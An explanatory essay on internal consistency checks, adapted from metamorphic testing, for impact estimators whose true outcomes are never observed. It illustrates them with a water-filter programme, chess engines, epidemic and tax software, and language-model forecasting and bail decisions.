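# Internal consistency checks for impact estimators when outcomes are unavailable

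## Scoring impact when outcomes are never observed

An impact estimator is a person, formula or computer model that takes a description of an option, such as a grant or a vaccination campaign, and returns one number for its total expected effect. Governments, charities and health agencies rely on these estimates to choose between very different options. Usually nobody finds out afterwards whether the number was right. Consistency checks are a partial remedy. A tester asks the same estimator several related questions and checks whether the answers fit together. If they don't, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without needing to know any of the true answers.

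In symbols, the estimator is a function $f$, and $f(x)$ is the score of the option that the text $x$ describes. Behind the score there is usually a sum. The analyst lists the option's effects, gives effect $i$ a probability $p_i$ and a size $s_i$, multiplies by a weight $w_i$ that converts the effect into a common unit, and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_i p_i \, s_i \, w_i$$

Take a programme that hands out 1,000 household water filters in a place called district A, and score it in healthy life-years (one person living one year in full health). With invented but not absurd inputs, the sum could look like this:

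| Effect | Probability | Size if it happens | Weight in healthy life-years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer child deaths | 0.6 | 3 deaths prevented | 50 per death | 90 |
| Less diarrhoea | 0.75 | 4,000 bouts prevented | 0.002 per bout | 6 |
| Lower medical bills | 0.8 | $30,000 saved | 1 per $1,000 | 24 |
| **Total** | | | | **120** |

Real estimates include more effects. *Water Quality Interventions* (2022), from GiveWell, a US nonprofit that researches charities and recommends grants, also counts deaths at age five and over and the extra income that children who drank clean water may earn as adults. GiveWell's *Uduma — In-line Chlorination Pilot* (2024) gives a full calculation for a water-chlorination programme in Mali and Burkina Faso. For Mali, it starts from a cost of $7.80 a year for each child under five and a rise of 49 percentage points in the share of those children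 drinking treated water. It ends with an estimate that, at full scale, the programme in the two countries would be 12 times as cost-effective as handing out cash. The sum can also be over people instead of effects. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) expresses the social welfare of a deployed AI model as a weighted sum of each individual's welfare.

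Some estimators skip these steps. An experienced grant officer or a language model may read the description of the filter programme and directly estimate 120. A consistency check still works on such estimators, because it needs only the descriptions they are given and their estimates.

Unlike the probabilities and sizes, the weights are value judgements. No survey could establish that $1,000 saved is worth one healthy life-year. So there is a true score only once someone has fixed the weights, and even then the estimator can be wrong about the filters, the water and the children.

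### Why the true score is missing

Some effects appear too late to inform the decision to fund them. For example, if clean water in infancy raises a person's earnings, the evidence appears decades after the donor has spent the money.

Other outcomes are too rare to observe directly. If the filters prevent three deaths, nobody can identify the three children, and the effect appears only as a slightly lower death rate across a very large group. In the trials that Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023) pooled in *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, about 1.7% of young children in the untreated groups died each year. At that rate, a trial would need to follow roughly 14,000 children in each arm for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of a quarter at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if it assigned whole villages instead of individual children. Most trials therefore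 measure diarrhoea as reported by caregivers, which Kremer and Tan (2020) warned in *Water Treatment and Child Survival* "may or may not be a good proxy" for deaths.

Kremer and colleagues asked the researchers behind 52 trials for whatever data they had on deaths. Eighteen trials had usable data, and pooling them gave an estimate that water treatment lowers the odds of death by 24–27%. The uncertainty range for the 24% figure is 7% to 37%, and the estimate averages over many places and methods. In the January 2023 version, which had 15 trials, only two tested filters. An analyst scoring 1,000 filters in district A has to apply that average to a product and a place that it barely covers.

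The outcome of the option not taken is also never observed. The effect of the filters is the difference between district A with them and district A without them, and only one of those will ever exist. Sometimes the decision itself makes a prediction impossible to check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a prediction that a suspect will reoffend, which nobody can verify if the court jails the suspect.

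Following up on a grant can improve an impact estimate and still leave the impact itself unmeasured. GiveWell's *Lookback*, published in September 2025, reviews a grant of about $65 million for chlorine dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. The grantee had installed the dispensers as planned and slightly under budget, but a new survey suggested that about 40% fewer people in Kenya used them than routine monitoring had indicated. GiveWell assumed a 25% shortfall in the other two countries, where it had no direct evidence of one, and cut its figure for deaths prevented in 2022 and 2023 from about 2,300 to about 1,900. The new figure is better informed, but it is still an estimate, because nobody had measured the effect of chlorination on deaths under the grant or the death rate the programme areas would have had without it. GiveWell did not think it feasible to measure either. It is also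 still unclear whether other donors would have paid for the programme.

Even a perfect record of events would not be enough to check the score, because the score is an expected value. Suppose the filters all clog in the second month and prevent no deaths. The table lists a 40% chance of that sort of failure, so the 90 healthy life-years on its first line may still have been exactly the right expectation. Scoring the estimator properly would require outcomes from many comparable programmes, because a single outcome is only one draw from the range of possible results.

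### The oracle problem and the form of a check

Software testers have faced the same difficulty. A test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the program's output is correct. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Weyuker (1982) studied programs for which testers have no practical oracle. A tester can look up whether a given year is a leap year, but for most real programs, according to the review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), the right answers are not available in advance and are laborious to work out by hand.

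Software testers have several partial methods for checking a program when they don't know the correct output, and each has a counterpart for impact estimators. They can state a condition that any correct output must meet. For example, the filter programme cannot yield more healthy life-years than the people it reaches have left to live. They can also run two programs that should agree, much as a foundation might have two analysts score the same grant, though the analysts may share a mistake. Or they can run one program on related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be. This method is called metamorphic testing, and the required relation is called a metamorphic relation. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives a toy example in which a tester checks that a squaring program returns the same output for a number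 and its negative, which doesn't require knowing the correct square.

Fluri and colleagues put this into a general form for models whose answers nobody can verify. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the true answers, which exist although nobody knows them. A check consists of a relation $P$ between inputs and a relation $Q$ between answers, chosen so that whenever $P$ holds for the inputs, $Q$ must hold for the true answers. The estimator passes if its own answers obey the same rule:

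$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

Suppose the estimator gives 120 for 1,000 filters in district A and 110 for 1,100 filters in the same district. Here $P$ is "the second programme is the first plus 100 filters" and $Q$ is "the second estimate is at least as high as the first". The pair is a violation because $P$ holds but $Q$ does not.

When $P$ holds, true answers always satisfy $Q$. These two answers violate $Q$, so at least one of them is wrong.

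That argument doesn't identify which scores are wrong. If the true scores are 100 and 110, the estimator overrated the smaller programme. If they are 120 and 132, it underrated the larger one, and if they are 150 and 165, it was wrong about both. All three cases fit the same violation, and choosing between them requires information from outside the check. A pass proves far less than a violation, because false answers can also satisfy $Q$.

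### Hard and soft rules

In the example, 110 might be right. Perhaps district A's repair crew can barely keep 1,000 filters running, and adding another 100 would overstretch it so much that more filters are broken at any one time. "More filters do at least as much good" is a soft rule because it depends on an assumption, here that the extra filters don't interfere with the others. A hard rule holds in every case. For example, writing "1,000" as "one thousand" should not change the score, because it cannot change what the programme does.

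Fluri and colleagues mostly keep to hard rules. This makes their tests sound, meaning that every violation they find is a real error. It also makes the tests less complete, because a tester who accepts only hard rules has fewer of them and will miss errors that softer rules would have caught. Terragni's group used softer rules for language tasks, such as "a paraphrase should not change the answer". Terragni reports that about 62% of the 937 violations the group inspected by hand were genuine faults. The rest included cases where the paraphrase had changed the meaning and cases where the two outputs differed but were both acceptable.

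A false-alarm rate near four in ten is tolerable if someone reads the violations before acting on them, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting an estimator automatically. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* similarly describes oracles in general as useful aids that will sometimes miss faults or flag correct behaviour.

Testers can often harden a soft rule by writing its assumption into the question. If both descriptions state that repair staff grow in proportion to the filters and that every filter goes to a household without one, an overstretched repair crew can no longer explain a violation. A hard rule can also become soft in practice. Rewording an option should never change its score, but testing this requires paraphrases that keep the meaning, and Fluri and colleagues concede that some of their machine-written paraphrases may have changed it despite a manual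 check.

### Bias and noise

An estimator's error consists of bias, which all its answers share, and noise, which varies between them. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the difference with a shooting range. A team with a bent gunsight puts its shots close together in the wrong place, while a team of poor shots scatters them around the bullseye. From the back of the targets, where the bullseye is hidden, we can still see the scatter, but we can't tell the off-centre cluster from one that hit the centre.

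Without ground truth, an evaluator can measure an impact estimator's noise but not its bias. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman describes measuring noise by giving the same realistic case to people who do the same job and comparing their answers, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters' premiums to differ by about 10%, but the difference was closer to 55%.

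Kahneman also gives the arithmetic that connects the two kinds of error:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose the true score of the filter programme is 100. One estimator, run five times, gives 118, 121, 120, 119 and 122. Its bias is 20 and its squared noise is 2, so its mean squared error is 402. A second estimator gives 80, 120, 100, 90 and 110. It has no bias and a squared noise of 200, so its mean squared error is 200, about half that of the first. But an evaluator who doesn't know the true score can see only the spread of the estimates, so the first estimator looks much better.

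Language models that judge which of two texts is better can be inconsistent, and they can also be consistent but biased. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models the same comparisons 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two texts between trials, so some of that disagreement may come from a preference for one position and not from chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models and found two that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.95, but strongly preferred one position. For one of them, Qwen 3 8B, the first text's win rate was 19 percentage points away from 50%.

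Swapping the two texts exposed the position bias because it changed their positions but not their quality. Repeating the question would never have exposed it. Consistency checks can detect biases that depend on a feature the tester can vary while the true answer stays the same or changes in a known direction. The swap would not detect a bias that doubles every score.

### The families of checks

For the filter programme and its score of 120, the main families come down to these requirements:

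- Monotonicity: if the same filters came with free spare parts and nothing else changed, the score should not fall below 120.
- Dominance: a filter model that does at least as much good in both wet and dry years, and more in one of them, should not score lower than the original.
- Additivity: if 1,000 filters in a distant district B score 80, and neither programme affects the other, the two together should score 200.
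- Agreement between comparisons: an estimator that rates the filters twice as good as a deworming programme, and the deworming programme three times as good as a cash grant, should rate the filters six times as good as the grant.
- Invariance: the score should stay at 120 when someone rewords the description or lists the same facts in another order.
- Coherence: the probability that most filters still work after two years and the probability that they do not should add up to 1, and the average of the scores for those two cases, weighted by their probabilities, should be 120.

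## How a suite of checks is built and run

Each requirement on this list is a relation between scores, and it becomes a test once a tester has inputs to run it on. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, break metamorphic testing into four steps. If the tester has chosen the monotonicity requirement for the filter programme, the steps are:

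1. Take a source input, such as the description of 1,000 filters in district A.
2. Edit it as the relation prescribes to get a follow-up input. Here the edit adds free spare parts and changes nothing else.
3. Run the estimator on both descriptions.
4. Compare the scores. If the programme with spare parts scores lower, record a violation.

The tester writes each relation once and can then apply it to any number of programmes. Terragni's group used 36 relations to produce about 560,000 tests of language models.

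The method began with *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), which argued that tests that find no errors, which testers usually put aside, can be starting points for new tests aimed at errors the old ones missed. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to tell whether a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from c to a must equal the distance from a to c. And if the route passes through b, the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to the total. Chen and colleagues wrote a version of the program with one faulty line, which replaced a stored distance with a newer one even when the old one was shorter. The program's answer of 34 for the distance from c to a looked plausible, but running the reversed route and the two part-routes exposed the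 fault.

Clark, Prifling and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software*, applied the method to Covasim, an epidemic simulator that informed COVID-19 policy in several countries. Covasim has 64 input parameters, its results vary from run to run, and for most scenarios nobody knows the correct output. Its existing tests exercised 88% of the code, but many of them required the user to judge whether the output was right. Clark and colleagues ran 30 simulations in which the vaccine was open to everyone and 30 in which the elderly had priority, each with 50,000 simulated people. Priority for the elderly should raise infections, because younger people spread the virus more, but it should not raise the number of people vaccinated. Infections rose by about 2,400, as expected, but the number of people vaccinated also rose, by about 483,500, which is 9.7 times the simulated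 population. The developers later confirmed that they had fixed the bug.

The infection check passed in the same runs where the vaccination check failed, so a suite with only the infection check would have missed the bug. A much simpler check, that the number of people vaccinated cannot exceed the population, would have found it without comparing scenarios.

### Finding relations for an impact estimator

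Many relations follow directly from the weighted sum. In the filter example, lower medical bills have a probability of 0.8 and are worth 30 healthy life-years if they happen. If the analyst raises that probability to 0.9, a spreadsheet's score should rise by exactly 0.1 × 30 = 3. If a grant officer or a language model gives only the final score of 120, the tester doesn't know what probability the estimator used and can only require that the score not fall.

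Other checks come from written rules. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, worked with legal and tax experts to extract 16 relations from the US tax authority's publications. One is that if two taxpayers differ only in age, the older should fare at least as well. Another concerns a tax credit for low earners, which in 2020 was unavailable to couples filing jointly with an income above $56,844. The open-source program they tested broke this income rule in all of the more than 18,000 generated cases. A funder's published weights can supply similar checks for an impact estimator. If the funder counts $1,000 saved as equal to one healthy life-year, two programmes should score the same when their only difference is that one saves $1,000 more and the other adds one more healthy life-year.

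Such relations go out of date when the rules change. Married people filing separately could not claim the credit in 2020 but could in 2021, so Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues had to update that relation. A foundation that revises its weight on income would have to revise every relation that trades income against deaths.

Language models can propose relations, but someone has to check them. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models write 3,475 relations for software libraries, checked each by hand, and judged 77.3% applicable. Only about half of the 12,351 test programs the models built from these relations were valid.

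Experts also get relations wrong. Clark and colleagues tested a program that draws random lines across a window and reports an average over the window's area. According to a published relation, the window's width should not affect that average, but widening the smallest window lowered it significantly. They attributed the drop to a flaw in the relation, not in the program, because lines are less likely to cross a very small window, and suggested that the relation specify a minimum size.

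### Checking the test cases

A faulty follow-up input produces a false alarm even when the relation is correct. For example, a language model writing the version with spare parts might, while rephrasing, drop the sentence saying that every filter goes to a household without one. A lower score would then be reasonable.

False alarms from faulty follow-ups matter most when the estimator is good. If 20 of 1,000 pairs of descriptions have a faulty follow-up that triggers an alarm, and the estimator truly violates the relation in 1% of the remaining pairs, the tester sees about 30 alarms, two-thirds of them false. If the estimator's real violation rate were halved, about 80% of the alarms would be false.

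The safest way to avoid faulty follow-ups is to generate both descriptions from the same table of facts, changing one entry between them. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues could do this because a tax return is already a set of fields. For free text, a second reader can list every difference between the two descriptions, and the tester can discard any pair with a difference that the relation doesn't specify. Preferably, this reader hasn't seen the scores, because someone who knows that the score fell can usually find a way to justify the drop.

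Generated inputs can also be impossible. In a 2023 study of the chess engine Stockfish, Méndez and colleagues used randomly generated positions, some of them illegal. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the study in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) and reported that the engine either crashes on such positions or scores a board that could never occur. The equivalent for an impact estimator would be a programme that gives 5,000 filters to a village of 300 people.

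### Telling violations from noise

If an estimator's scores vary from run to run, a single pair of scores is weak evidence of whether it is consistent. For example, an estimator might have perfectly consistent average scores, 120 for 1,000 filters and 132 for 1,100, but a standard deviation of 20 between single runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 28, so the larger programme will score lower in about a third of pairs.

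Averaging reduces this noise. With $n$ runs on each side and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per run, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 20\sqrt{\frac{2}{8}} = 10 \quad \text{for 8 runs per side.}$$

A fall of 30 points is therefore three standard errors. If the two programmes had the same average score, noise would produce a fall that large about once in 740 checks. The threshold matters more as the suite grows. In 1,000 such checks, a threshold of three standard errors gives one or two false alarms, while a threshold of two gives about 23.

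A strict threshold also misses real violations. If the true fall is exactly 30 and the threshold is 30, the tester detects it only half the time. With 23 runs per side and the threshold still at three standard errors, the tester detects it about 98% of the time. Detecting a true fall of 10 as reliably takes about 200 runs per side.

Testers call this approach statistical metamorphic testing. It checks averages across runs, and the review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) points out that a statistical oracle cannot show whether a single test case passed. Users may care about single runs, however. A foundation that runs its estimator once per grant will get the reversed rankings that averaging hides, so it also needs to know how often single runs violate the check.

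Fluri and colleagues found that language models gave different forecasts when a question was reworded. They also asked the exact same question four times to check for randomness, which accounted for less than 20% of the large inconsistencies.

Even without noise, the tester has to decide how big a difference counts as a failure. Martin and colleagues compared Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions with those of their mirror images, in which the two sides swap places. Stockfish measures advantage in hundredths of a pawn. A pair failed only if the difference exceeded both an absolute and a relative tolerance. About 31% of pairs failed with tolerances of a tenth of a pawn and 5%, and about 10% failed with tolerances of one pawn and 50%. A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance, and a tester who picks the tolerance after seeing the results can get almost any rate.

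### What zero failures show

For most estimators nobody can try every input, so testers usually sample. If the estimator violates a relation in a fraction $v$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independently drawn cases all pass is $(1-v)^n$. With 300 passes and no failures, the largest violation rate that still had a 5% chance of producing this result solves

$$(1-v)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad v \approx 0.0099.$$

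If 300 tests produce no violations, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. For $n$ tests with no violations, this upper bound is approximately $3/n$. One violation in 300 tests would raise it to about 1.6%.

The bound holds only if the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are ten rewordings each of 30 programmes, and the rewordings of a programme tend to pass or fail together, the effective number of cases is closer to 30, and the bound rises to almost 10%. Even a violation rate just under 1% may not be reassuring, since a foundation that makes 2,000 comparisons could run into nearly 20 violations.

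The bound also holds only for the distribution the cases came from. Martin and colleagues took 21,000 positions from real games on the chess site Lichess and ran Stockfish to a depth of 20 half-moves, where Méndez and colleagues had used 10. For one of the symmetries, the failure rate averaged 3.4% across tolerances, much lower than on the original positions, and was close to zero for differences above 0.3 pawns. Similarly, a bound from testing an impact estimator on health programmes in East Africa does not apply to a grant to a climate think tank.

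The result of a check can also depend on the estimator's settings. Martin and colleagues found a position from a Magnus Carlsen game that a chess engine evaluated the same as its mirror image at search depths of 19 and 21 but not at 20. For a language model, the equivalent settings would be the prompt, the model version and the amount of reasoning allowed. A tester should use the same settings the funder will use.

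### Searching for violations

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare violations. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, which scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling rights doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. Across 200,000 random positions of this kind, the score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% but by more than 0.75 in only 0.02%.

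They then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random boards and gives each a fitness, which is the difference between the engine's scores for the board and for the same board rotated by 180 degrees. It keeps the boards with the largest differences, swaps pieces between pairs of them, makes small random changes such as moving a piece to another square, and repeats this for up to 20 generations before starting afresh. The algorithm needs only the engine's scores and no access to its internals. Both methods examined 50,000 boards with the engine at a stronger setting, and Fluri and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm three times:

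| Change in score greater than | Random search | Genetic algorithm, range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

Fluri and colleagues summarise this as up to nine times more failures, but that figure applies to the most extreme failures, and random search found more of the small ones. The algorithm's percentages also don't estimate how often the engine contradicts itself in ordinary use, because the algorithm looked for boards that produce contradictions. A tester should sample boards at random to estimate the violation rate and use the search algorithm to find out how bad the violations get.

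The same search could work on an impact estimator whose descriptions come from a table of facts. The algorithm would vary the number of filters, the cost and the district, and keep the pairs with the most contradictory scores. If the estimator is noisy, the algorithm will also keep pairs whose scores contradict each other only by chance. Among 1,000 pairs with no real difference, and a standard error of 10 points on each measured difference, the largest fall in score will be around 32 points by chance alone. The tester should therefore rerun the worst pairs and count only the new scores.

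Fluri and colleagues found some violations in ordinary play too. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move, but its estimate of Black's chance of winning dropped from 68% to zero after the move. Searching eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced failures of this kind by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Violations like these may not be faults in the program. Martin and colleagues traced most of Stockfish's violations to the order in which the engine lists the legal moves. Reflecting a board changes that order, so a search that stops early examines different lines of play. When they forced the same order on both boards, most of the differences vanished, and in a sample of 200 realistic positions the violations always disappeared once the search went deep enough. They conclude that the violations are a feature of how chess engines search and not a bug.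 That seems right about the code, but a player who stops the search early still has two different scores for equivalent boards, at least one of which is wrong.

### Measuring a suite with planted faults

If an estimator passes every check, either it is consistent or the checks are weak. Testers can measure how weak the checks are with mutation testing. They put one known fault into each of several copies of a program, run the suite on every copy, and count how many copies fail at least one check. *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) uses this method for simulation models whose correct behaviour nobody fully knows.

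In a small example, Chen and colleagues altered a program that looks up numbers in a sorted list so that it skips one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. A search for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 still returns the correct position, but searches for the neighbours 18 and 40 both fail.

With a spreadsheet, planting a fault means changing a formula. With a language model the tester can't easily edit the part that matters, but can alter the scores it returns or the descriptions it receives. Here are four faults for the filter estimator and three relations. The descriptions have 200 words for each district alone, 400 for the two together and 320 for a reworded version of district A:

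| Planted fault | 1,100 filters score at least as high as 1,000 | Districts A and B together score the sum of both | Rewording leaves the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all filters after the first 1,000 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Adds 10 points to descriptions over 300 words | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Subtracts prevented deaths instead of adding them | Fails | Passes | Passes |
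| Doubles every score | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The suite detects three of the four faults. It would still detect three without the rewording relation, because the sum relation also detects the fault with long descriptions. No relation in the suite detects the doubling, and adding more relations of the same kinds would not change that.

A detection rate of three in four applies only to the faults the tester planted. Real estimators may have quite different faults, and a tester who writes both the faults and the relations is likely to overlook the same things in each. So planted faults are better for comparing two suites, or for finding relations that detect nothing, than for estimating how many real faults a suite would miss.

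Relations that almost any program satisfies add very little, even though they look good in a report. If the rewording relation allowed a change of up to 100 points, it would detect none of the four faults. One relation in the chess studies was that replacing a rook or bishop with a queen should never worsen that side's evaluation. Martin and colleagues confirmed that Stockfish very rarely violates it. This could mean that the relation is weak or that the engine is sound on this point, and planting faults in the engine would help show which.

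Passing a check is stronger evidence that an estimator is fault-free when fewer faulty estimators would also pass. Suppose a tester thinks an estimator is equally likely to be faulty or fault-free, and a fault-free one always passes. A pass then raises the chance that the estimator is fault-free from 50% to 51% if 95% of faulty estimators would also pass, and to 77% if only 30% would.

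## Monotonicity and dominance

Suppose an estimator scores 1,000 filters in district A at 120 healthy life-years and 2,000 filters in the same district at 110. The scores exclude cost, so cost can't explain the larger programme's lower score. Taken at face value, the scores mean that distributing another 1,000 filters causes a net loss of 10 healthy life-years.

The requirement at stake is monotonicity: an option that is improved in some respect and worsened in none should not score lower. List an option's effects as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_k)$, each measured so that more is better. Monotonicity then requires

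$$x_i \ge y_i \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \ge f(y).$$

An option $x$ dominates an option $y$ when $x$ is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A monotone estimator never scores a dominated option above the one that dominates it. But it may score them equally, so an estimator that gives every programme a score of 120 passes all tests of this kind. To catch such an estimator, the tester has to require a strictly higher score wherever the improvement has some value.

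The weighted sum from the first section is monotone as long as no weight is negative, because one more unit of effect $i$ changes the score by $p_i w_i$. If a spreadsheet that computes this sum fails a monotonicity check, someone has probably typed a wrong sign or cell reference. Scores that a grant officer or a language model assigns directly from a description are not guaranteed to be monotone.

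One real programme seldom dominates another. If two programmes differ on $k$ effects, and each is equally likely to be ahead on any effect independently of the rest, one dominates the other with probability $2 \times (1/2)^k$. This is one pair in four when $k = 3$ and one in 512 when $k = 10$. A tester will therefore usually have to create dominated options by editing descriptions.

### When more of something does harm

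Whether 120 and 110 are a violation depends on what the extra filters do, because the rule above is about effects and filters are an input. Besides overstretching the repair crew, the second thousand filters could take up the time of nurses who would otherwise vaccinate children. Chlorine is a clearer case, because doubling the dose may make the water taste so bad that families go back to the untreated well.

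An impact estimator predicts the effects of inputs and then values those effects. More of a good effect is always at least as good as less of it, but more of an input may not produce more of the effect. The tester can deal with this in two ways.

One option is to state the check in terms of effects. The two descriptions might agree on everything, including three child deaths prevented, except that the first programme prevents 4,000 bouts of diarrhoea and the second prevents 8,000. The second programme cannot be worth less than the first. This rule has no exceptions, but it tests only how the estimator values effects, and when the estimator is a spreadsheet, that is the part least likely to go wrong.

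The other option is to keep the check over filters and harden it, as in the first section, by stating in both descriptions that the second thousand filters take nothing away from the first thousand or from other services. A score of 110 is then an error. This version also tests the estimator's predictions, where most of the uncertainty lies, but its reliability depends on how complete the tester's list of possible interference between filters is.

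The rule also applies to totals and not to ratios. A programme twice the size can easily do less good per dollar, so a drop in cost-effectiveness from 12 times cash to 10 would be no violation. (Whether 2,000 filters should score close to 240 is a question about additivity.)

### Dominance when the outcome is uncertain

Here are four filter models, with invented figures for healthy life-years in a dry, an average and a wet year. Each kind of year has a probability of one third.

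| Filter model | Dry year | Average year | Wet year | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| Sturdy | 60 | 130 | 200 | 130 |
| Fine-mesh | 190 | 70 | 130 | 130 |
| High-flow | 50 | 120 | 250 | 140 |

The sturdy model dominates the original because it does at least as much good whatever the weather, and more good in two kinds of year.

The fine-mesh model does worse than the original in average and wet years, so it does not dominate state by state. It does have first-order stochastic dominance over the original, which means that for every threshold $t$ it is at least as likely to exceed $t$, and for some threshold it is more likely. In rising order, its outcomes are 70, 130 and 190, and the original's are 60, 120 and 180. It is certain to exceed 65, while the original does so with probability two thirds. Both exceed 100 with probability two thirds, and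 only the fine-mesh model can exceed 185.

$$P(X > t) \ge P(Y > t) \text{ for every } t$$

For outcomes that cannot be negative, the expected value is the area under this curve, $E[X] = \int_0^\infty P(X > t)\,dt$. If one option's curve is never lower than another's and sometimes higher, that option has a higher expected value, so an estimator of expected effects should score the fine-mesh model above the original.

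The high-flow model has the highest expected total, but it doesn't dominate the original because its worst outcome is lower than the original's worst. Ranking it first therefore requires the full sum.

Stochastic dominance depends on the probabilities. If 80% of years are wet and the rest are split evenly between dry and average, the original's expected total rises to 162 and the fine-mesh model's stays at 130. An estimator that assigns a high probability to wet years could therefore rate the original higher without being inconsistent, unless the tester states the probabilities in both descriptions. The sturdy model ranks above the original whatever the probabilities.

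Even an option that is better in every state can have a lower expected total if choosing it changes how likely the states are. Suppose the filters yield 140 if the local government maintains them and 40 if it doesn't, with an 80% chance that it does. The expected total is 120. Free spare parts raise the two outcomes to 145 and 60, but they also lead the government to cut its maintenance budget, and the chance of maintenance drops to 50%. The expected total falls to 102.5, even though both outcomes improved. The tester can rule this out by stating in both descriptions that the government's decision doesn't depend on the parts.

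### Sporting records and bail decisions

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran two monotonicity tests on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, using snapshots from March of that year. The results are now out of date, but the test designs can also be used for impact estimators.

The forecasting test used 50 questions, each asked for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Some were about sporting records, such as the men's 100 metres, where the record time cannot rise. The others asked how many people would have achieved some feat by a given year, or how often some event would have occurred, and those totals cannot fall. (The rule for records is very slightly soft, because officials can annul a record for doping.)

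Fluri and colleagues scored each set of five forecasts by $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the order they should follow. Scores range from 0 for a perfectly ordered set to 1 for a perfectly reversed one, and they counted any score above 0.2 as a strong violation. At temperature zero, 42% of GPT-3.5-turbo's sets and 16% of GPT-4's were strong violations. At a higher temperature, the rates were 26% and 12%.

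These rates leave out many smaller contradictions. If a model swaps two neighbouring years and gets the rest in order, the set contains an error but scores only 0.05. The measure also gives some legitimate forecasts a score above zero. A forecast that the 100 metres record stays at 9.58 seconds until 2036 and then falls scores 0.15 because it contains ties. A count of sets containing any reversal would have been easier to interpret.

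Noise explains some of the reversals. Fluri and colleagues repeated several questions six times and plotted the spread of answers for each year. For some questions, one could draw a line through the spreads that moved only in the required direction, but for at least one GPT-4 question, no such line existed.

In the bail test, GPT-3.5-turbo read short criminal records of 1,560 suspects and decided whether to release each on bail. For each suspect, the researchers wrote five worse records and five better ones by switching the charge between misdemeanour and felony or changing the number of earlier offences. For 78 suspects (5%), the decision moved the wrong way. In the example they print, the model would grant bail if the suspect had committed an additional crime.

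Only ten of the 78 were full reversals between yes and no. The rest involved an answer of "undecided". The model was also tested on ten comparisons per suspect, so failures on 5% of suspects could mean failures on as few as 0.5% of comparisons. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model did better here than in forecasting because a record consists of only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. A model that applies a simple rule consistently can still make bad legal decisions.

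They asked whether a suspect should be released, since releasing someone because of an extra offence is unfair whatever the risk of reoffending. Earlier studies had asked whether a suspect would reoffend within two years, and it is conceivable, if unlikely, that beyond some point an extra offence lowers that risk. They also tried the reoffending question and saw similar inconsistencies, but those count as errors only if the true risk rises as the criminal record grows.

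### Dominated options in health surveys

Health economists have run dominance tests on people for decades. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments that differ in a few attributes, such as benefit, risk and cost. Researchers then use a statistical model to estimate how much weight people give to each attribute. Many surveys include a question in which one treatment is at least as good on every attribute, and researchers count how many respondents choose the other.

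Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, reviewed 112 such surveys published in 2015, of which 28 had a dominance test. They obtained data for 14 of the 28. The share of respondents who chose the dominated option ranged from 0% to 21% across these 14 surveys and exceeded 10% in only one, where neither option in the test actually dominated the other.

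Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026), in *Guidance or Misdirection?*, put the usual failure rate higher, at 10–20%. One of their two sources is Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019), *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, which collected results of up to six consistency tests on 55 data sets from 21 researchers. The most common test there flagged respondents who always pick whichever option is best on one attribute, a pattern called "attribute dominance" that is different from failing a dominance test. Tervonen and colleagues' lower figures may be too low, since half of the researchers they contacted never sent data, and a researcher with a high failure rate has less reason to reply.

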